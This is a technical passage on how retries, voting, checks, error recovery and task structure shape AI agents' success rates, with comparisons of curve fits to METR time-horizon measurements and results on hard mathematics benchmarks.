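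Brown and colleagues found a large shortfall when they tested an open model from DeepSeek on real software issues. The model solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt. If every issue had that success rate, five attempts would have solved 58%, but they solved 29.6%, and reaching 56% took 250 attempts. That still beat the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43%. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole set, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%.

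Gains from retrying can also shrink quickly. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the research organization Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on 290 very hard mathematics problems, 32 times each. The model solved 29% in one run and 46% in at least one of the 32. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. Epoch AI then ran ten of the unsolved problems another hundred times each, without success.

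That doesn't prove that the success rate was zero. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, its chance of solving the problem is 1 in 1,024, and a thousand attempts at such problems would all fail 38% of the time. Epoch AI's rough guess was that GPT-5 would level off below 50%, though it could not rule out very slow growth without a limit.

Adding runs of other models raised the total to 57%. Most of those problems were solved in at least two of the six groups of runs, which suggests that different models tend to fail on the same problems. A new source of information helped more here than many repeated runs. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system solved, while the 32 GPT-5 runs solved one such problem.

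A system's design can also make parallel attempts depend on each other. In Bolzano, several agents start each round from the same notes, and Zámečník and colleagues warn that if a wrong lemma gets into the notes, later agents may repeat it with growing confidence.

### How hard tasks produce a power law

On a single task, the chance that all m attempts fail shrinks exponentially as m grows. Brown and colleagues found much slower progress when they averaged over many tasks. The negative logarithm of coverage, which nearly equals the share of unsolved tasks when that share is small, often followed an approximate power law, meaning that each doubling of m reduced it by about the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* how both findings can be true.

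Let g(p) be the density of tasks with single-attempt success rate p. After m attempts, the expected share of unsolved tasks is

U(m) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^m g(p) dp

For large m, (1 − p)^m is close to e^(−mp) for the tasks that still matter, and close to zero unless p is around 1/m or smaller. After a thousand attempts, for example, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with a p of about 0.1% or less. Only the shape of g near zero then counts. Suppose that near zero

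g(p) ≈ C p^(b−1)

where C and b are positive constants. If b = 1, the tasks are spread evenly near zero. If b is smaller than 1, they pile up there. Putting this into the integral and substituting x = mp gives

U(m) ≈ C m^(−b) ∫₀^∞ x^(b−1) e^(−x) dx = C Γ(b) m^(−b)

The last integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which doesn't depend on m, so the unsolved share falls as m^(−b). The evenly spread tasks in the table have b = 1, so doubling the number of attempts halves their unsolved share. The tasks bunched near zero have b = 1/4, so doubling the attempts leaves 84% of their unsolved share, and halving it takes 16 times as many attempts.

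Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions, if the average follows a power law, the density near zero must have this shape. In Brown and colleagues' data on 128 mathematics problems, they found that each problem's failures shrank exponentially and that the success rates were concentrated near zero as the power law requires.

Using such a curve to predict the results of many more attempts is risky, because N runs per task can't distinguish a success rate well below 1/N from zero. If some tasks have a success rate of exactly zero, the curve eventually flattens below 100% instead of following the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues reduce the problem by fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates, taking into account how many tasks had no observed success. On artificial data with a known power law, this method estimated the exponent with about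 a tenth as much error as fitting a line to the averages. It still assumes that tasks with no observed success follow the same distribution as the rest.

### Repeated attempts at open problems

Open problems stated in Lean are close to ideal for retrying, because the checker is reliable and a failed attempt costs only money. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures for their difficulty and interest. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four settled none.

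They then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, often with more money per attempt.

| | Fixed-budget run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures settled | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Total cost | roughly $20,000 | over $220,000 |
| Cost per settled conjecture | roughly $10,000 | over $44,000 |

The three additional results cost about $67,000 each. On most conjectures, Astra either always succeeded or always failed. It settled one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. All 172 attempts on another 56 conjectures failed. Across all 61 conjectures, about 7% of attempts succeeded. If the success rate had been 7% on every conjecture, Astra would have settled about a dozen at least once instead of five.

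The larger budgets may have contributed as much to the gain as the extra attempts, because every success on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300 (from $363 to $1,384). One of these successes came in the original run, for $405, but it doesn't count toward the benchmark score because Astra's actual prices turned out to be higher than the ones used to enforce the limit.

Separate runs sometimes found different arguments. Astra settled two of the conjectures in every attempt, producing six solutions of one and four of the other. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that each set contains three distinct arguments. Astra settled another conjecture in half its attempts, and its two solutions were essentially the same.

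One AI system may solve a problem that another has failed to solve. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI.

Agents succeed far more often, and with less money, on easier open problems. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, again with Lean as the checker and with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Settled conjectures cost between $6 and $10 on average. With a limit of $200 per conjecture on a set of 100, Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 29% and Claude Fable 5 settled 44%.

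One can also spend the money on one longer attempt instead of several separate ones. Moalla and colleagues' agent, h1, submits a proof to a Lean-based checker and, if the checker rejects it, writes a summary of what it has learned and continues from there. On five open Erdős problems, one long attempt by h1 did better than three attempts by a simple rival agent, at a lower average cost per success. It could also be cheaper than running h1 several times. A fresh attempt loses what earlier failures revealed, which probably explains part of the difference.

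Where a single run of h1 fell short of more specialized systems, restarting on the unsolved problems closed most of the gaps, but often cost more than extending the original run.

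## How combined structures bend the curve as difficulty rises

So far, tasks have differed in their number of parts or attempts, while each part kept the same chance of success. The parts can also get harder. A textbook on quantum field theory and one on fractions may both have ten chapters, but each chapter of the first is harder to get right.

Suppose an AI system completes a part of difficulty d with probability

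p = 1 / (1 + e^d)

At d = 0 the chance of success is 50%, and each unit of difficulty divides the odds by e, or about 2.7. We can express difficulty in human time by setting d = ln t, where t is the number of hours one part takes a person. Then p = 1/(1 + t), which is METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of one hour.

Now compare a single part with a task of ten parts that must all succeed, and with a task that has ten routes, one of which is enough. If the parts are equally hard and independent, and a success is easy to recognize, the success rates are

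- one part: 1 / (1 + e^d)
- ten parts, all needed: 1 / (1 + e^d)^10
- ten routes, one needed: 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−d))^10

| Human time per part or route | One part | Ten parts, all needed | Ten routes, one needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 85% | practically 100% |
| 5 minutes | 92% | 45% | practically 100% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 11% | practically 100% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 4 hours | 20% | practically 0 | 89% |
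| 12 hours | 8% | practically 0 | 55% |
| 60 hours | 1.6% | practically 0 | 15% |

The ten-part task has a 50% success rate when (1 + e^d)^10 = 2, so e^d = 2^(1/10) − 1 = 0.072 and d = −2.63. Each part then takes a person 4.3 minutes. The task with ten routes reaches 50% at d = +2.63, where each route takes a person 13.9 hours.

The curves also differ in shape. To raise success from 50% to 99%, the single part has to become 4.60 units easier, the ten-part task 4.27 units and the ten-route task 2.10 units. In human time, that means tasks about 99, 71 and 8 times shorter, respectively. The next table gives the human time at other success rates, as a multiple of each task's 50% horizon.

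| Success rate | One part | Ten parts, all needed | Ten routes, one needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1/999 | 1/717 | 1/14 |
| 99% | 1/99 | 1/71 | 1/8.1 |
| 90% | 1/9 | 1/6.8 | 1/3.6 |
| 80% | 1/4 | 1/3.2 | 1/2.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| 1% | 99 | 8.1 | 71 |

A person has to do all ten parts of the conjunctive task, so the whole task takes ten times as long as one part, but the ratios stay the same.

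### Why the two curves are lopsided

The last two columns mirror each other because the chance that all ten parts succeed at difficulty d equals the chance that all ten routes fail at difficulty −d.

On easy tasks, each part or route fails with a probability of about t. A task that needs all ten parts fails with a probability of about 10t, so halving the human time halves the failure rate. A task that needs any one of ten routes fails with a probability of about t^10, so halving the human time cuts the failure rate roughly a thousandfold. On hard tasks, each part or route succeeds with a probability of about 1/t. The task with ten routes then succeeds with a probability of about 10/t and the task with ten parts with about 1/t^10, so doubling the human time halves the success rate with ten routes and cuts it roughly a thousandfold with ten parts.

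AI success rates on a conjunctive task therefore approach reliability slowly as the task gets easier and fall quickly as it gets harder. On a disjunctive task, AI becomes reliable earlier and still succeeds occasionally when the problems are hard.

The same happens if the task stays fixed and the system improves. Suppose a task has ten one-hour parts that must all succeed. A system whose 50% horizon for a single part is one hour completes the task 0.1% of the time. At a horizon of 10 hours it succeeds 39% of the time, at 100 hours 91% and at 1,000 hours 99%, so the last tenfold improvement adds much less than either of the first two. If the task instead has ten 60-hour routes and any one of them is enough, increasing the horizon from one hour to 10 and then to 100 raises the success rate from 15% to 79% and then to 99.99%.

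### What happens with many parts

Ten parts are already close to a simpler limiting curve. Give each part a general slope β, so that p = 1/(1 + t^β), with t measured in units of the part's 50% horizon. A task with n parts then succeeds with probability

(1 + t^β)^(−n) = exp(−n ln(1 + t^β))

If n is large, the task has a reasonable chance only when every part is very reliable, which means that t^β is small. For small values, ln(1 + t^β) is nearly t^β, so the curve approaches

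success ≈ exp(−n t^β)

This is a Weibull curve with κ = β. With β = 1 it is the exponential curve. For m routes the outcome is in doubt only when each route nearly always fails, so t^β is large, and the same reasoning gives

success ≈ 1 − exp(−m t^(−β))

For ten parts with β = 1, the first limit gives a 50% horizon of 4.2 minutes per part, compared with the exact value of 4.3, and a factor of 69 between the 50% and 99% horizons, compared with 71. The second limit is less accurate, giving a factor of 6.6 compared with the exact value of 8.1. The first limit also holds for parts whose curves aren't log-logistic, as long as the failure rate on very easy parts is proportional to t^β.

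In practice, longer tasks probably have more parts and also harder ones. Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, suggests that an ideal model would include both, though he expects the data to be too noisy to fit the additional parameters. The limiting curve at least shows what to expect. Suppose that as a task's total human time T grows, the number of parts grows as T^a and the length of each part as T^(1−a). Then n t^β grows as T to the power

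κ = a + (1 − a)β

κ is 1 if only the number of parts grows, and β if only their length grows. With β = 0.6 and growth split evenly between the two, κ is 0.8. So the fitted shape can be below 1 even if all the parts within a task are equally risky and the hazard therefore doesn't decline while the agent works.

### Tasks that tolerate some failures

Many tasks lie between "all" and "at least one". A student may pass an exam with nine right answers out of ten, and a report can be useful despite a weak paragraph. If a task needs at least r of its n independent parts, its success rate is the sum of the chances of exactly r, r + 1, and so on up to n successes:

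success = Σ (ways to choose j of n parts) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j), for j from r to n

| Parts needed, out of ten | 50% horizon per part | 99% horizon per part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 minutes | 3.6 seconds | 71 |
| 9 | 12 minutes | 57 seconds | 12 |
| 8 | 21 minutes | 3 minutes | 7.0 |
| 5 | 73 minutes | 17 minutes | 4.3 |
| 1 | 13.9 hours | 1 hour 43 minutes | 8.1 |

Allowing one failure in a ten-part task, instead of none, makes the 50% horizon 2.7 times longer and the 99% horizon 16 times longer. The 99% horizon grows more because it now takes two failures to ruin the task, and on easy tasks two independent failures are much rarer than one. In general, a task that needs r of its n parts to succeed is ruined by n − r + 1 failures, so on easy tasks the failure rate is proportional to t^((n−r+1)β). On hard tasks the success rate is proportional to t^(−rβ). The curve is steepest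 overall when about half the parts are needed, because then the failure rate falls quickly as tasks get easier and the success rate falls quickly as they get harder.

### A chain with checks and retries

An agent can also make a conjunctive task more forgiving by checking each step and retrying it if the check fails.

Suppose a task is a chain of ten steps that would each take a person 15 minutes, a length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time. Without retries, it completes the chain 0.8^10 = 11% of the time. If it can try each step up to three times and the check is perfect, it fails a step only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. It then completes the chain 0.992^10 = 92% of the time, and makes only about 12 attempts in total.

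Retrying the whole chain up to three times helps much less, with a success rate of 29%. Both methods allow at most 30 attempts at steps, but retrying the whole chain only succeeds if the system gets all ten steps right in a single run.

A real check also accepts some wrong results. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* proves a lower bound that accounts for this:

success ≥ [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^n

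Here R is the number of attempts allowed per step, ρ is the largest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α is the largest share of accepted results that are wrong. The system can fail at a step by using up all its attempts or by accepting a wrong result. The formula is a lower bound because a later step might repair an earlier failure. It assumes that attempts at the same step are independent and that a rejected attempt leaves nothing behind that could affect the next one.

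More attempts reduce ρ^R but don't change α. In the example, suppose the check accepts all right results and 5% of wrong ones, and that accepting a wrong result ruins the task. The success rate is then 82% with three attempts per step and only 88% with unlimited attempts.

Imperfect checks also bring back the slow approach to reliability. Suppose p = 1/(1 + t) and a check accepts a fraction f of wrong results. The earlier formula then gives 1/(1 + ft) as the share of accepted results that are right. Unlimited retries with such a check therefore produce the same curve as no retries, except that every horizon is 1/f times longer, or 20 times longer when f = 5%.

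| Ten steps, all needed | 50% horizon per step | 99% horizon per step |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 4.3 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| Up to three attempts at the whole chain, perfect check | 10 minutes | 88 seconds |
| Up to three attempts at each step, perfect check | 41 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| Unlimited attempts at each step, check accepts 5% of wrong results | 86 minutes | 72 seconds |

Unlimited attempts with the weaker check give twice the 50% horizon of three perfectly checked attempts, but a much shorter 99% horizon. Judging by the 50% horizon alone, you would choose the wrong method for work that has to be reliable. With many steps and R perfectly checked attempts at each, the curve approaches exp(−n t^(Rβ)), so retries multiply κ by R.

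Long chains need very accurate checks. The bound guarantees 99% success over 100 steps only if fewer than about one in 10,000 accepted results are wrong. The number of attempts is a smaller problem. The paper gives a hypothetical chain of 100 steps in which the check rejects half of all attempts and at most 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the chain succeeds more than 95.6% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average, although the limit would allow 1,200. The paper's experiments don't test the bound, since they use pairs of separate mathematics problems and repeated answers to arithmetic problems instead of long chains with checked steps.

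### Voting instead of checking

If there is no check, a system can answer the same step several times and take the most common answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If all wrong votes go to a single rival answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

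1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Since (1 − p)/p = e^d for the parts in this comparison, this becomes 1/(1 + e^(kd)). Voting multiplies the slope by k and leaves the 50% point unchanged. It makes easy steps more reliable but hard steps less reliable, because when each vote is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is wrong even more often. If the wrong votes are split among many answers, the right answer can still win with less than half the votes.

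Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, handled one move and received the strategy and the current position. With k = 3, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

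The formula makes this less surprising. If the model got one move in 1,000 wrong, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues saw in its shorter responses, it would almost never finish the puzzle with a single attempt at each move. Requiring a lead of two votes would give it a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three would give it a 99.9% chance. At that error rate, each additional vote in the required lead allows a chain about 1,000 times longer.

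The result depends on steps small enough for repeated answers to match exactly. If each call had to produce many moves, two correct answers would rarely agree. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. The model also didn't have to plan, because it was told the strategy. Few real tasks come with a known strategy and a million steps of nearly equal difficulty.

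### Recovery from mistakes

An agent can retry a step only if it can return to the state before the mistake, but agents often notice an error only later and have to work back to that state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) models this with an absorbing Markov chain, in which the agent moves between states such as planning, calling a tool or retrying until it ends in success or failure. The probability of each move depends only on the current state.

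Suppose an agent working on a task is either on track or off track after a mistake. At each step, an on-track agent has a 1% chance of finishing the task and a 2% chance of making a mistake. An off-track agent has a 20% chance of getting back on track and a 5% chance of ruining the task for good. Otherwise the agent stays in the same state. It therefore recovers from 80% of its mistakes, because it is four times as likely to get back on track as to ruin the task.

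To find the chance of success, put the probabilities of moving between the two states into a matrix Q and the chance of finishing from each state into a vector R. If the agent starts on track, its chance of eventual success is the first entry of

(I − Q)^(−1) R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix contains the expected number of steps spent in each state. Here the agent spends 71.4 steps on track on average, each with a 1% chance of finishing, so it succeeds 71.4% of the time. If it could never recover, it would succeed only a third of the time.

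For these two states, the calculation simplifies to

success = s / (s + u(1 − c))

where s is the chance of finishing per step, u the chance of a mistake and c the share of mistakes from which the agent recovers. Halving the mistakes and halving the share that it can't repair have the same effect. Both raise the success rate to 83%.

If a mistake-free run takes L steps on average, then s = 1/L, and the formula becomes 1/(1 + Lu(1 − c)). This is a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1, but only because the agent in this model is equally likely to finish at any step. If the task needs a fixed number of steps on track, the decline is exponential, and the success rate at 100 steps is 67%. In both versions, recovering from 80% of mistakes makes every horizon about five times longer without changing the shape of the curve. The curve becomes steeper if mistakes on harder tasks are also harder to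 repair.

Tran-Truong and Le have only tested their method on artificial data. They generated 400 runs from each of seven known Markov chains, fitted the model to half of the runs and predicted the cumulative success rate of the rest to within 5.3 percentage points. As they point out, this doesn't show that real agents behave like Markov chains. Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, would break the Markov assumption unless the states also recorded past mistakes.

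Such memory can be easy to miss. In 15 artificial datasets, the next step depended on the last two states instead of one. A test of when runs succeeded did not reject the simple model in any of them, but a direct comparison with a model that uses the last two states rejected the simple model in all 15.

### When the parts share their luck

Most of these calculations assume that parts succeed or fail independently. At the other extreme, the outcome of every part could depend on the same thing, such as whether the system knows a certain programming language. Then either all ten parts succeed, with probability p, or none do. "All ten succeed", "at least one succeeds" and "at least eight succeed" are the same event, so all the structures have the success curve of a single part, 1/(1 + e^d).

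Without any assumption about how the parts are related, the chance that all n succeed can be anywhere from 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, up to p. For ten parts that each succeed 99% of the time, the range is 90% to 99%, and assuming independence gives 90.4%, close to the bottom. The chance that at least one of n routes succeeds can be anywhere from p to np, or to 1 if np is larger than 1. For ten routes that each work 1% of the time, the range is 1% to 10%, and assuming independence gives 9.6%, close to the top.

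Tran-Truong and Le prove that shared variation moves both results toward p, raising the chance that all attempts succeed and lowering the chance that at least one does. Their proof covers attempts that share something, such as a prompt or the difficulty of the task. Parts that compete for the same budget could move the results away from p, because time spent on one is unavailable to the others.

A little correlation between routes can greatly shorten a disjunctive task's horizon at high reliability. If all ten routes share one outcome in 10% of runs and are independent in the rest, the 50% horizon per route falls only from 13.9 hours to 12.1, but the 99% horizon falls from 1 hour 43 minutes to 6.7 minutes. When ten parts must all succeed, the same correlation barely changes the 99% horizon but raises the success rate on one-hour parts from 0.1% to 5%. The main effects of correlation are that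 the disjunctive task becomes less reliable when routes are short and the conjunctive task's success rate stays further above zero when parts are long.

Meyerson and colleagues found correlated errors even in single moves of their puzzle. The first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Throwing out badly formatted and overlong responses reduced the problem. Two wrong votes are much more dangerous than one because they can put a wrong answer almost far enough ahead to win.

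Shared luck can also turn an exponential curve into a log-logistic one. In Hilton's model, a task is as hard as its hardest subtask. The task draws n random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each subtask, and the system draws N numbers to represent its ability. It succeeds if its largest number is higher than the task's largest. Since any of the N + n numbers is equally likely to be the largest, the chance of success is

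N / (N + n)

If n is proportional to human time, this is exactly a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. The task is also equivalent to a conjunctive one. If the system's largest number is x, it can do each subtask with probability x and all n with probability x^n, which is an exponential curve. Because the system draws x only once for the whole task, its overall success rate is the average of these exponential curves over x, which is the log-logistic curve.

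In the discussion of Hilton's post, Ord proposed a different model, in which the system must complete subtasks of random difficulty one by one. He wasn't sure what curve this would produce. If the difficulties are drawn independently, the average success rate still falls exponentially with the number of subtasks, because the average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages. Variation in difficulty therefore flattens the average curve only if the subtasks within a task share some of that variation.

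Hilton compared his predicted slope of 1 with METR's early data and found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI models. Most were slightly below 1, which he would expect if human times are a noisy measure of the number of subtasks. He considers both the constant-hazard model and his own incomplete, because the first leaves out recovery from small errors and the second leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one.

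## Which curve fits the measurements

Of the task structures described so far, a constant hazard gives an exponential curve, a large number of required parts gives a Weibull curve, and parts that tend to succeed or fail together can give a log-logistic curve. Researchers have fitted all three curves to METR's results, along with some that are not based on a theory of tasks.

Near the 50% horizon, most of these curves fit about equally well. Their predictions differ for much shorter or much longer tasks, where the evidence is weakest.

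### What each curve assumes

On very easy tasks, the curves differ in how fast the failure rate falls as tasks get shorter. If the hazard is constant, halving the human time halves the failure rate. Halving the time divides the failure rate by 2^κ on a Weibull curve and by 2^β on a log-logistic curve. If the exponent is 0.6, the failure rate falls by a factor of only about 1.5, so some failures remain even on tasks that take a person seconds.

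On very hard tasks, the success rate falls fastest if the hazard is constant, because each doubling of the human time squares it. Under a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1, each doubling only halves the success rate. A Weibull curve with κ a little below 1 lies between the two.

All three formulas predict near-perfect success if the task is short enough. A reliability ceiling removes that assumption by multiplying the log-logistic curve by a number such as 0.995, so that at least one attempt in 200 fails however trivial the task. The Cauchy curve does something similar, because it approaches 100% extremely slowly:

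success = 1/2 + arctan(β ln(h/t)) / π

A spline is a curve made of polynomial pieces joined smoothly. Researchers usually require only that it never rises as tasks get longer. Fitting one takes few assumptions about success on easy or hard tasks, but the fit gives no basis for predicting success on tasks shorter or longer than those in the suite.

The next table compares five hypothetical curves, each with a 50% horizon of two hours. The 80% horizon is 39 minutes for the constant-hazard curve and 30 minutes for the other four.

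| Curve | Success on 5-minute tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 97% | 0.4% | 104 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Weibull (κ = 0.82) | 95% | 2.2% | 41 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Log-logistic (β = 1) | 96% | 11% | 73 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Log-logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 96% | 11% | 39 seconds | none |
| Cauchy | 90% | 14% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

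A tester would need roughly 2,000 independent tasks of that length to tell a 95% success rate from a 96% one, but METR's suite has 228 tasks of all lengths. The differences at 16 hours are larger, but METR has few tasks that long.

### Hamilton's fits and Ord's change of mind

In the blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, Hamilton (2026) fitted both a Weibull and a log-logistic curve to each model's results on METR's tasks. κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for the people who had attempted the tasks.

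A lower κ makes the curve flatter at both ends. If two Weibull curves both have a 50% horizon of two hours, the one with κ = 0.6 gives a success rate of 90% on five-minute tasks and 9% on 16-hour tasks, while the one with κ = 0.37 gives 81% and 22%. Because people have the lower κ, they would do better than AI systems with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Pooling people of different ability may again explain part of the difference.

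Hamilton's results persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard he had proposed in 2025. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord explained that he changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a Weibull curve can never fit worse than its special case, the exponential. With κ below 1, the success rate is higher on tasks beyond the 50% horizon and lower on shorter ones than it would be under a constant hazard. Ord also claims in the title that the hazard declines during a single task, which is harder to infer from a curve fitted across many tasks.

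The measurements count against the exponential curve, but they don't yet favour the Weibull over the log-logistic. Hamilton compared the two fits with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. Both formulas have two parameters, so the penalty was the same. The Weibull scored better for seven models and the log-logistic for seven, while a joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the log-logistic. Hamilton and Ord still lean toward the Weibull because they find it a more plausible account of how agents fail.

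### Where the "twentieth" comes from

To illustrate how much the choice of curve matters, Ord says the Weibull 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the log-logistic 99% horizon. Both curves come from Hamilton's analysis, and Ord doesn't name a particular AI model.

The ratio depends on κ, so a twentieth is not a general conversion factor. If the two curves agree exactly at 80% and 20% success, the range in which Hamilton found their horizons to be basically equal, the Weibull 99% horizon is e^(−0.81/κ) times the log-logistic one. That is about a quarter for κ = 0.6 and a ninth for the human value of 0.37. A ratio of a twentieth would require a κ of about 0.27, lower than any of the values above. Ord's figure therefore probably comes from a pair of fits that already differed somewhat in the middle, or from a rough reading of a chart. Hamilton gives factors of 10 and 100 for higher success rates,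 but he prints "99.9%" for both, so the source of Ord's figure remains unclear.

If tasks are so easy that the failure rate is around 0.01%, Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

### METR's comparison on Claude Opus 4.6

Alexander Barry made a wider comparison for METR in March 2026. He concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, because a model near the upper end of the task suite has few tasks to pin its curve down. Besides METR's usual log-logistic fit, he tried eleven alternatives:

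- a log-logistic curve with one slope for all AI models
- two versions with a reliability ceiling of 99.5%, one of which allows attempts at the same task to be correlated
- a Weibull and a Cauchy curve
- a log-logistic and a Cauchy curve fitted by least squares, a method that reacts less to rare surprises
- four methods without a fixed formula, including a spline and a rolling average over tasks of similar length

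Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Other models' horizons generally varied less. Most of the alternative methods lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raised the 80% horizons, but the results generally stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals.

Much of the disagreement comes from failures on trivial tasks. Suppose a system fails one of ten attempts at tasks that take a person a few seconds. This result is about 40 times less probable under a curve that predicts 99.9% success on these tasks than under one that predicts 90%. A few such failures therefore make METR's fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon. The shallower slope also tends to raise the 50% horizon of a strong model, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the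 curve.

Barry demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A model can therefore score lower on METR's headline measure, the 50% horizon, because it got better at easy tasks.

Sometimes no smooth curve can match the results. The post *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on tasks of two to four hours. The curve METR used to estimate this model's 59-minute horizon was below the observed success rates for tasks between half an hour and two hours.

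To find out which method predicts best, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and compared their predictions with the results on the omitted family. The log-logistic curve with one slope shared by all the models did best on both of his measures. He had started with a separate slope for each model and pulled these toward their average. The harder he pulled, the better the predictions became, until all the slopes were the same. The Weibull curve, local regression and most of the other log-logistic versions performed about equally well.

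The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of curve. When Barry dropped the tasks whose statements and solutions are public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from removing the five research-engineering projects, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Barry found no sign that it had memorized them, and attributes the drop to the large effect that a few tasks can have on the result.

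### Errors in human times

Errors in the recorded human times also flatten the curve. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of two hours and a true slope of 2. It succeeds at 94% of half-hour tasks. But if half of the tasks labelled "30 minutes" really take 10 minutes and the other half take 90, it succeeds at 99% of the first group and 64% of the second, or about 82% overall. The failure rate triples because success falls more on the tasks that are longer than their labels than it rises on the shorter ones. Such errors therefore tend to make the measured 80% horizon too short.

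Barry tried two ways to correct for such errors, including the exaggerated labels of the longest tasks. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. The other method, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds increasingly large artificial errors to the human times, refits the curve each time and extends the trend back to zero error. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6. Except for the first 50% horizon, the uncorrected figures are calculated from the corrected ones and the percentage changes Barry reports.

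| Method | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon, uncorrected | 80% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, own slope | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | about 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Log-logistic, 99.5% ceiling | about 11 h | 7 h 4 min | about 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Log-logistic, shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | about 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
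| Weibull | about 11 h | 6 h 49 min | about 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |

The correction brings the four 50% horizons within about 15% of one another, so part of the apparent disagreement between formulas may come from how each one responds to the same errors. The correction is uncertain, and Barry warns against relying on the exact figures. When he added about as much error as the data already contain, the 50% horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%.

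Estimates of the 80% horizon can differ by far more than the table suggests. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. Barry replied to the post that a similar statistical model of his own gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AI models. He suspects that Moss's analysis treats some of the error in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

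### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All the formulas with a fixed slope assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption when they reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in October 2026. In the simpler of their two models, a system's odds of success depend on human time through

ln(odds) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the system's ability, and f is a spline that converts human time into difficulty. α differs between systems, but f and β are the same for all. If f were a straight line, this would be the log-logistic curve with a shared slope. The second model adds a random difficulty for each task and each task family.

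In both models, the success rate barely falls as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so a small improvement can greatly extend a system's time horizon. A system that solves 52% of two-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks has a 50% horizon between those lengths. If it improves by three percentage points on all of these tasks, its horizon rises to more than 30 minutes. Where the curve is steeper, the same increase takes a much larger improvement, so equal vertical distances on METR's plot of horizons against release dates don't represent equal gains in ability.

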